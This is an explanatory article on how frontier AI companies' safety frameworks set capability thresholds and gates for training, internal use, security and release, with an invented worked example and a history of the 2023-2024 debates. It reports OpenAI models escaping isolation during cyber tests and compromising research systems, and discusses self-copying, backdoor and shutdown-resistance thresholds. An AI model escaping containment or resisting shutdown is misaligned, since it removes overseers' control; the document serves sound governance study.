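# Deployment thresholds and gating conditions in frontier AI companies' risk frameworks

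## What release, internal-use and security gates are

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents that describe which dangerous abilities they look for in a new model and what they must have in place before they go further with it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed within months. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. The titles vary (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but most of the documents use what Anthropic (2026) calls an if-then commitment, in which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

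A gate is a condition a company must meet before it takes a step such as training a model further, letting its own staff use it, or releasing it. Related conditions cover how well the company protects the model against theft. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

### Weights, training and deployment

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and later rounds teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a model with a dangerous ability can exist on a company's servers well before any customer has access to it.

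Internal deployment means that a company uses its own model, for instance to write code or run research. External deployment means that people outside the company get access, whether everyone or a few selected testers. These users usually never receive the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to the company's computers, which run the model and return the answers. The company can therefore apply safeguards: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers), monitoring, identity checks and account bans.

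Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. So release safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights to itself, as METR points out in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some developers deliberately publish their weights and give up most of these controls.

Companies have begun to plan separate protections for each stage. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research. For internal deployment, it tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

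### The parts of a gate

A company starts from a threat scenario, a chain of events through which a model could lead to severe harm, and decides what counts as severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising this framework.

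From the scenario the company works back to a capability threshold, a description of the ability that would make the scenario realistic. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. For misuse, the definition usually turns on uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of doing the harmful thing. In the simplest form,

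uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success without it).

The second term depends on what "without it" means, which companies define differently. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google compares it with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with public research and existing tools such as internet search. Updating the baseline as search engines and free chatbots improve makes the same model look less dangerous than it would against a fixed baseline.

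OpenAI then runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert attempts to extract harmful help or laboratory experiments. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to get past refusals. It still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

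A model that reaches the threshold needs the safeguards required at that threshold. The company then judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. At its higher thresholds, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the use in question.

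Google also considers marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If a competitor sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, holding back a second one may protect few people. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and the total risk grows while each company's share looks small. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards for this reason only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust when marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed.

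At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, people inside the company make the final decision under the framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who can also decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Google leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" that it does not name.

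### The three capability areas most frameworks share

METR found that three threat scenarios are the most common. One is help with biological weapons, which many frameworks extend to chemical weapons. In this scenario, a person with some college biology who wants to kill people uses a model as a tutor. The model repeatedly explains why a culture is failing and what to change, until the person has produced a known pathogen that they could not have made alone.

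A criminal gang could use a model to carry out cyberattacks on several hundred hospitals. The model would find flaws in their computer networks, write code to exploit them and lock the patient records, at a pace that would otherwise take far more skilled people than the gang has. The same ability helps defenders find and repair flaws, which makes this area harder to restrict than biological weapons research. Anthropic lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattack.

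The remaining area, the automation of AI research, causes harm less directly. If a company hands most of its research to its own models, progress could speed up so much that new abilities appear faster than anyone can test for them. These might include skill at designing weapons or evading the company's oversight. A thief who stole such a research model could also use it to build a stronger one. This is why Google recommends its strictest protection of model weights for this area, using a scale from the research institute RAND.

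### Why one threshold sets several conditions

Some harms can occur before a model is released. A spy or a criminal can steal weights as soon as they exist. A model can also cause an accident inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal cyber tests, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but employees could do so earlier. Google judges that background checks and access limits are enough protection against employee misuse for now.

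A company that applied every safeguard from the first day of training would therefore spend effort on filters for users who do not exist yet. One that waited for release would leave the weights exposed for months. The frameworks of Google and OpenAI divide the conditions roughly like this:

| Step | What can go wrong | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Theft or tampering | A recommended security level for each main threshold | Security controls at the "High" threshold |
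| Further training | Accidents during training and tests | No deployment safeguards required | Safeguards at the "Critical" threshold; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Internal use | Accidents, sabotage by the model, misuse by staff | Safeguards for high-risk internal use, at the AI research and misalignment thresholds | At High for cyberattack, safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
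| Release | All of these, and misuse by customers | Safeguards and an acceptable residual risk at every threshold | At High for biology and cyberattack, safeguards against misuse |

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's two thresholds are High, for abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical, for abilities that create a new kind of danger.

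Where the strict gate sits depends mostly on the threat. A model that could tutor a weapon-maker is dangerous mainly in the hands of outsiders, so the strict gate comes before release. Rules that apply only at release would come too late for a model that could automate research, because its most important work happens inside the company. Conditions on training are the least developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

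### Safety margins and "cannot rule it out"

Companies test for a threshold before they expect a model to reach it, because safeguards take time to build and a model can gain ability between tests. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones to warn it that a model may reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. The gap between the two is a safety margin, but nobody knows how wide it should be. Anthropic began with a sixfold buffer in 2023 and dropped the figure a year later. According to the changelog to its current policy, the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

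When a model is inside the margin, the company cannot show that it is safely below the threshold, but has not shown that it is above it either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But high scores do not establish that the danger is real, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions well. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.

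When it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Under an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold or if the stronger safeguards were in place. A model that could not be shown to be far enough below therefore needed the safeguards. Applying them on this basis is called precautionary activation. It protects people as well as applying them after a confirmed finding would, but it provides weaker public evidence. Anthropic found that its uncertainty made a poor case for asking other companies and governments to act.

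Further testing sometimes quickly settles whether a model meets a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met it.

### An invented example

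Suppose a fictional company called Alder is partway through training a model. The numbers here are also made up, but Alder's rules resemble the published ones. A model reaches Alder's biology threshold if it can significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Alder's quick test has 200 questions about laboratory problems, with an alert line at 70 percent. The March checkpoint scored 58 percent, and the May checkpoint has now scored 74 percent.

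Alder follows up with a slower study. Forty volunteers with undergraduate biology attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles the hard steps of the real task. Twenty have the model with its refusals removed, and twenty have only a search engine. Nine people in the first group succeed (45 percent) and six in the second (30 percent), so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points. Because the groups are so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −15 to +45 points, and the model may help a great deal or not at all. Alder's rule is to treat a model as over the threshold unless it can argue convincingly that the model is well below it, and here it can't. The process has so far depended on judgement in the choice of 70 percent, the choice of a stand-in task and the rule about doubt.

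Alder lets the training run continue. Neither Google nor OpenAI would require a stop at this level. OpenAI requires one only for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological weapon without human help. But the score rose 16 points in two months, so Alder moves the next test forward to three weeks from now. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the score keeps rising, which Alder can only guess.

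The *weight security* condition applies immediately because the May checkpoint is already on Alder's servers. The company decides to defend against criminal groups and disloyal employees, but not against the best-equipped state agencies. Google reasons similarly about its biology threshold, arguing that the people who would gain most from such a model have modest resources and are unlikely to be skilled thieves. That argument is weaker if a more capable thief steals the weights and publishes them.

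Alder's programmers want to use the model internally to write code, and no customer can reach it yet. The company gives staff the version that refuses dangerous requests and keeps the unrestricted one for a dozen testers. A manager more worried about a malicious employee would want the classifiers switched on for staff as well. The biology score doesn't measure whether the model might damage the company's own systems, so Alder has to test for that separately.

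Before release, thirty outside experts test the finished safeguards by trying to get the model to help with weapons, and two succeed. Alder blocks both methods, but has to estimate how many others the testers missed. A rival already sells a model with a similar score and weaker filters, so the head of sales argues that releasing Alder's would add almost no danger. The head of safety answers that the rival could say the same about Alder. The company's advisory group recommends release with strict biology filters for the public and fuller help for vetted laboratories, and the chief executive agrees. Another chief executive with the same results could have delayed release for three months under the same rules, because the rules don't set a number for "acceptable" residual risk. Google acknowledges in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

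## The first frameworks of 2023

The idea behind these gates came largely from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a group that tested whether language models could act and spread on their own. ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR in December 2023, explained the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. Anthropic had released the first such policy a week earlier, with advice from the group.

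METR defines a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. "Scaling" covers anything that makes a system more capable, including better tools, better prompts, and larger training runs. A good policy would name the test results that signal danger, the protections needed to contain it, and a testing procedure that catches early signs. The developer would also have to be ready to pause and to let outsiders check that it was following the policy.

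METR illustrated this with a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. A developer that couldn't stop users from getting such help would have to keep everyone from using the model, including its own staff. A developer that couldn't protect the weights from theft would have to secure them as well as possible and build no more such models until its security was good enough. METR also considered models that might cause human extinction, or that might automate AI research and quickly lead to a model that could. It thought the protections needed for these might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule, in which case a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

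METR also suggested an exception. A developer might in some cases continue scaling if it believed that its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0

Anthropic loosely modelled its policy of September 19, 2023 on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) require stricter precautions for more dangerous systems, as the biosafety levels do for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic pointed out that the higher ASLs would cover systems nobody had built yet, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. It therefore described the first three ASLs and left the rest for later.

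ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. Anthropic placed its current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. Such a model may give out some information about weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of much practical use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it does either of two things:

- It substantially increases the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people can do with search engines and textbooks.
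- It shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

A model also counts as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1 percent of its training budget would give it one of these abilities. Retraining a model to stop refusing costs less than that, so refusals don't lower a model's level. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", but its 2026 policy allows arguments from marginal risk.

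Anthropic published a test for self-copying, though it called the tasks placeholders. Each of the five tasks was meant to take a skilled person two to eight hours. One was to write a worm that would spread a language-model agent across poorly protected computers, and another was to retrain an open model so that it hid a backdoor. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably improve a model that succeeds one time in ten until it succeeds much more often. Such a model would still fail all ten tries, and therefore the task, about 35 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Anthropic had no comparable score for biological weapons and was still working out with outside experts which threats to test for.

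Anthropic needed one set of safeguards to store an ASL-3 model and another to use it, even internally. To store the model, it needed security strong enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. To use the model, it had to show that leading experts could attack the finished system for many dozens of hours per topic without getting seriously dangerous help. It also had to scan for misuse and keep records of requests and answers for at least 30 days. Vetted researchers might get access to riskier abilities, such as biology for cancer research.

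### Testing as training grows

A model can cross a threshold in the middle of a training run, so Anthropic promised to test whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing that training the model would have taken without any improvements in method, so a run counts double if a better method gets the same result from half the computing. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

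It aimed to set the alarm early enough to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the level it considered dangerous. If a model trained with 100 units of effective compute falls just short of the alarm, the next test comes at 400 units. In the worst case, the model passed the alarm point immediately after the first test, which puts the danger level at about 600 units. Effective compute can then grow by another half while the testers finish.

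The sixfold buffer works only if someone can tell which test score corresponds to one-sixth of the dangerous amount of compute. Anthropic acknowledged when it dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late and had run some tests without certain basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

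### The promise to pause

Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could scale its models faster than it could meet the safety requirements. If a model reached a warning threshold and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and investigate.

Anthropic's next step depended on what the investigation found. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its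 finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become a real constraint within a year or two.

Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 and its tests before training its first ASL-3 model, and to define ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model. It would then always have rules for the next model without having to guess them all in 2023. Its early sketch of ASL-4 included models that could keep themselves running in the real world despite ordinary attempts to shut them down, and models that would greatly help a malicious AI program. Protecting such a model might require keeping out states helped by many employees and by the model itself. In February 2026, after nine months of using ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still described its higher levels as largely undefined. The rewritten framework it published that month dropped the commitment to pause.

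The board could change the 2023 policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. In an emergency, Anthropic might also loosen its restrictions substantially, for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help in defence. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

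### OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework

OpenAI took another approach in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated December 18. It sorted dangers into four categories and graded each one Low, Medium, High or Critical. Low meant roughly that a model added little to existing tools. The other levels were as follows, with CBRN standing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:

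| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example twice as fast | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets by itself, or carries out a detailed attack plan | Finds and exploits flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and carries out new attacks from a goal alone |
| CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training create one | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or does the whole job without people |
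| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing or conversation | Matches a person who can change opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Completes chains of actions and acquires resources | Carries out new, open-ended research tasks that help AI improve itself | Survives and copies itself unaided, steals its own weights, or does AI research with no human help |

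Each category got one score before mitigation and one after. For the first, OpenAI would test versions of the model without safeguards, including some it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It would then run the same tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

The highest score across the categories determined what the company could do. Numbering the levels from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical, the rules were:

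- Release the model only if its highest score after mitigation is 2 or less.
- Develop it further only if its highest score after mitigation is 3 or less.
- Strengthen security if its highest score before mitigation is 3 or more.

OpenAI had to start preparing even if it only forecast that a model would reach High or Critical. If a model was Critical before mitigation, the company also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

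Take a model with these invented scores:

| Category | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Medium |
| CBRN | High | High |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Medium |

The company has to strengthen security because two categories are High before mitigation. It can continue training the model but can't release it, because CBRN is still High with the safeguards on, and lower ratings in other categories don't offset that. The company then limits detailed biology answers to vetted laboratories, a kind of restriction OpenAI accepted as a possible mitigation. If a new round of tests puts CBRN at Medium, the company can release the model.

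Now suppose training continues and the cybersecurity score before mitigation rises to Critical. If safeguards bring it down to High, the company can't release the new version, but it can keep developing the model if it has the evidence about unprompted behaviour. If the score stays at Critical, the company can continue only work that makes the model safer.

OpenAI would release models rated Medium or lower, and a Medium model could give trained experts meaningful help with a known weapon. OpenAI considered that risk limited because experts already have the knowledge and a reputation to lose. It also called its levels speculative, and its sample scorecard was only a template, with letters in place of percentages. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, objected that a company could hardly "adopt" a framework with only illustrative tests and a scorecard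 it had not launched. OpenAI replaced the four levels with two in its 2025 rewrite.

### Fixed safeguards or a maximum score

Anthropic listed the safeguards each level required, whereas OpenAI set the highest risk score it would accept once its safeguards were in place. An outsider with enough access could check whether Anthropic kept records for 30 days or scanned requests for misuse. But if the list is wrong, a company can complete it and still have a dangerous model. OpenAI could choose whatever safeguards worked and change them as attacks changed. Its decision then depended on the score after mitigation, and a model can look safe at that stage because the testers didn't find the right way around its refusals. Anthropic also relied partly on test results, since it required an ASL-3 system to withstand attacks by experts.

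The designs differed more on training. Anthropic would stop a run if a model neared ASL-3 before the required security was ready. OpenAI promised to have stronger security by the time a model reached High, but did not specify what would happen if that security was late. It limited further development only at Critical. However, OpenAI had already described its top level in all four categories, while Anthropic had postponed defining ASL-4.

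### Conditional commitments or an immediate pause

Some campaigners in 2023 wanted companies to stop scaling immediately. METR argued that people who feared catastrophe and people who thought it too early to worry could instead support a policy of stopping development only if tests found dangerous abilities. This depends on accurate tests, and METR acknowledged that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

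Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause should be able to say what would end it, and that this condition could go into a scaling policy. In his view, people without such a condition want a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic because companies and governments would have to give up benefits they already had. They would more readily agree to a commitment that required them to give up only future benefits, and only if models developed certain abilities. Governments could then turn the companies' commitments into law.

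Hubinger's plan relied on a distinction between what a model can do and what it would do. He thought that researchers could, with careful work, reliably test whether a model could copy itself, but that they did not yet know how to test whether it would try to. He therefore argued that policies should openly leave the safety test blank for models that might be able to take control from people, and that researchers should fill it in later. If they never found a good test, scaling would stay blocked.

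In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause, including on the production of some computer hardware, would reduce the risk more than even very good scaling policies. But it would be costly and politically difficult. If only Western countries stopped large training runs, chips would continue to improve and accumulate, allowing a rapid catch-up later, and some development would move to places with weaker rules. Christiano thought that a very good, well-implemented scaling policy might cut the risk about tenfold. That could still leave a 1 percent chance of extinction, which he agreed people could reasonably refuse to call "responsible".

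Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, would also have chosen a global pause. *We're Not Ready* (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on something like the current path. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and therefore had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He worried about a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that left researchers free to improve chips and algorithms, because progress might be much faster after the ban than before it. He saw scaling policies as a compromise that could help people who disagreed about much else agree that some conditions would justify stopping.

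### Vague thresholds and self-enforcement

The most detailed criticism came from Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Campos compared the policies with practice in other dangerous industries. Companies in those industries first set a limit on how likely a given harm may be, then search systematically for hazards, estimate the risk from each and reduce it until it falls below the limit. For instance, the US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep core damage below one event in 10,000 years.

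Anthropic gave no such figures. It called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, and Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Thresholds for ability have the same problem. One of METR's examples was a model that would make most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing a biological weapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if the model did this for only a tenth of those people, which nobody could answer without a limit on the risk itself. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and similarly recommended risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

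Christiano conceded that Anthropic's tests were extremely rough, but thought that concrete thresholds were still a clear gain. He put the chance that the thresholds would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. On the other side, some of the forecasters and researchers whom Campos asked put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. All these figures were personal judgements, and nobody had accident records from which to calculate them. Campos answered that nuclear engineers had also lacked good data in the 1970s, and that making estimates anyway had made them more careful.

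Commenters on Karnofsky's post also disputed whether Anthropic had made clear when it would stop. One defended the policy by citing the commitment to pause and the test-based definition of ASL-3, while another objected that the policy gave neither the length of a pause nor the conditions for ending one. The policy did require Anthropic to define the next level and put its security in place before ending a pause. Anthropic had already described that security for ASL-3, but if a model neared a level not yet defined, the company would be deciding during the pause what it had to do to resume.

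This was part of a wider objection that the companies enforced their own rules. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its board could change the policy. Christiano thought this was better than nothing but no replacement for effective independent oversight. OpenAI promised outside audits of its scorecard, but its own advisory group would decide how often to hold them.

Campos was especially worried by the exception for dangerous rivals, which he called the "white knight clause". He argued that any AI company could use it, since they all believe they are among the good ones. METR would have required the company to explain itself to the authorities, but Campos doubted that this would restrain anyone if the state was so inattentive that a company needed to step in. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version. OpenAI's beta had no such exception, but the company added one in 2025.

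### Cover for continued scaling

Other critics objected mainly to the policies' effect on governments. The name "responsible scaling" implied that scaling would continue, and Campos suggested calling them "voluntary safety commitments" instead. A commenter under Christiano's post argued that the policies created a perception of safety and would help companies write the regulations meant to control them.

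METR changed its text in response. In the original opening, preserved in ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Practices*, it called the policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes and hoped they would not prevent development when it was safe. On October 26, METR added that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and were no substitute for regulation. Christiano and Karnofsky had the same view of regulation, and Christiano added that he would have had serious reservations about scaling policies if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

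The real disagreement was arguably over whether there was time for the policies to lead to stronger laws. A defender replying to Campos agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but expected that adopting them would make stronger laws easier to pass and that there would be many more chances to do so. Campos thought there was too little time. He asked for an example of any industry that had greatly raised its standards within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes.

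Later events partly support both sides. As Anthropic wrote in 2026, other companies adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish theirs. It also found that government action had been slow and that safety had gained little ground at the US federal level. Hubinger had hoped for laws that would block scaling until developers could show that their models were safe. By early 2025, a reader looking back at Hubinger's post thought such laws were unlikely to come in time, and considered it wrong to describe voluntary policies as pauses done right.

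## New thresholds and public commitments in 2024

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the framework covered risks beyond the reach of existing models and that the company aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. Four days later, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. In October, Anthropic rewrote its policy after a year of working under it. None of these documents gave a figure for acceptable risk, which Campos had asked for in 2023.

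### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). As in the current framework, each one was the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a given path. In biology, Google's researchers observed that many dangerous pathogens are out of reach of non-experts because they don't know how much harm the pathogens could do or how to obtain and use them. A model that filled those gaps would remove the obstacle, so Google set the CCL at the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Experts already have much of this knowledge, so Google set a separate CCL for models that could help them develop new threats.

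Two of the first seven CCLs concerned models that speed up or automate AI research. The other five were:

| Area | What the model can do | Path to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware | People could misuse it in many ways, on a scale that is hard to limit |
| Biology, non-experts | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known threat | More people could carry out a deadly attack |
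| Biology, experts | Significantly help an expert develop a new threat | A few new or enhanced pathogens could be exceptionally harmful |
| Cyberattack, automation | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations | Attacks become cheap enough to carry out in large numbers |
| Cyberattack, amateurs | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for example on critical national infrastructure | Attacks that now take great skill no longer do |

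A CCL can describe something people can already do. Attackers with little skill can break into poorly protected organisations today, and Google was worried about how many such attacks a model could make. Google's autonomy CCL covered only people misusing a model, and Google left models that act against people of their own accord to a later version of the framework.

Google planned "early warning evaluations", tests that a model would pass some time before it reached a CCL. It aimed to run them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass before its effective compute came within a factor of six of the CCL. Because the next test was also due after a sixfold increase, a model might in the worst case pass only as it reached the CCL. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same sixfold buffer but required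 a test at every fourfold increase, which left some time to react.

If a model reached a warning threshold in testing before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or add other measures such as more precise tests. It therefore did not have to stop after a warning. In either case, it committed not to let a model reach a CCL without appropriate security, and not to deploy one that had reached a CCL without appropriate safeguards against misuse.

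### Separate scales for theft and misuse

Anthropic's ASLs combined security and protection against misuse in one level, while Google drew up a separate scale for each. Google's five security levels ran from ordinary corporate controls to systems in which almost nobody can access the weights. Its first deployment level consisted of general safety training and filters. At the second, the company would add safeguards aimed at the dangerous ability. At the third, it would set a maximum number of incidents in advance and release the model only after testers had shown that the safeguards could keep incidents within that limit. The fourth level would prevent all access to the ability, and Google called achieving this an open research problem.

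With two scales, a company can respond to the risk of theft without restricting customers equally. Strict security slows the company's own researchers, while strict deployment rules can block legitimate users, especially when their questions closely resemble an attacker's. Dragan and colleagues acknowledged both drawbacks and wanted to weigh a model's benefits against its risks when choosing safeguards.

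But the first version did not assign a level on either scale to any CCL, so readers could not tell which safeguards a particular capability would require. Google said it would work this out as it learned more, and later versions recommended a security level for each CCL.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed sixteen signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Each committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

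AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how it had chosen them and give examples. It would develop or deploy a model further only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds.

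The commitment covered development as well as release, but each company chose its own threshold and judged whether a model had crossed it. A company that set a very high threshold could therefore keep the promise without ever holding back a model. Under the text, companies were to consult "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and make it possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. They could change their approach if they explained why in public. Yoshua Bengio, who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would have to accompany it.

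The number of signatories later rose to twenty, and twelve of them published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list the group keeps up to date, included all twelve by March 2025, soon after the deadline, although xAI's was still a draft. Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still reported eight missing frameworks that November.

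At Seoul, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, companies were still setting their own. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that these differed so much that outsiders had trouble comparing them or checking whether a model had crossed one. They feared that a company could adopt a weaker threshold while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors, who would then be under pressure to weaken theirs too.

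### Anthropic's second policy

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, an ASL was both a grade for a model and the set of safeguards it needed. Anthropic separated these in version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024. Capability Thresholds now determined when the company had to strengthen its safeguards, Required Safeguards determined how, and "ASL" referred only to the safeguards. Anthropic could now require stronger security for one ability without also requiring stronger protection against misuse. Google's two scales also allowed this.

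Version 2.0 had two thresholds. A model reached the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic would compare this with what the same people could do using the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. Such a model needed ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. The second threshold, for automated AI research, required at least ASL-3 security.

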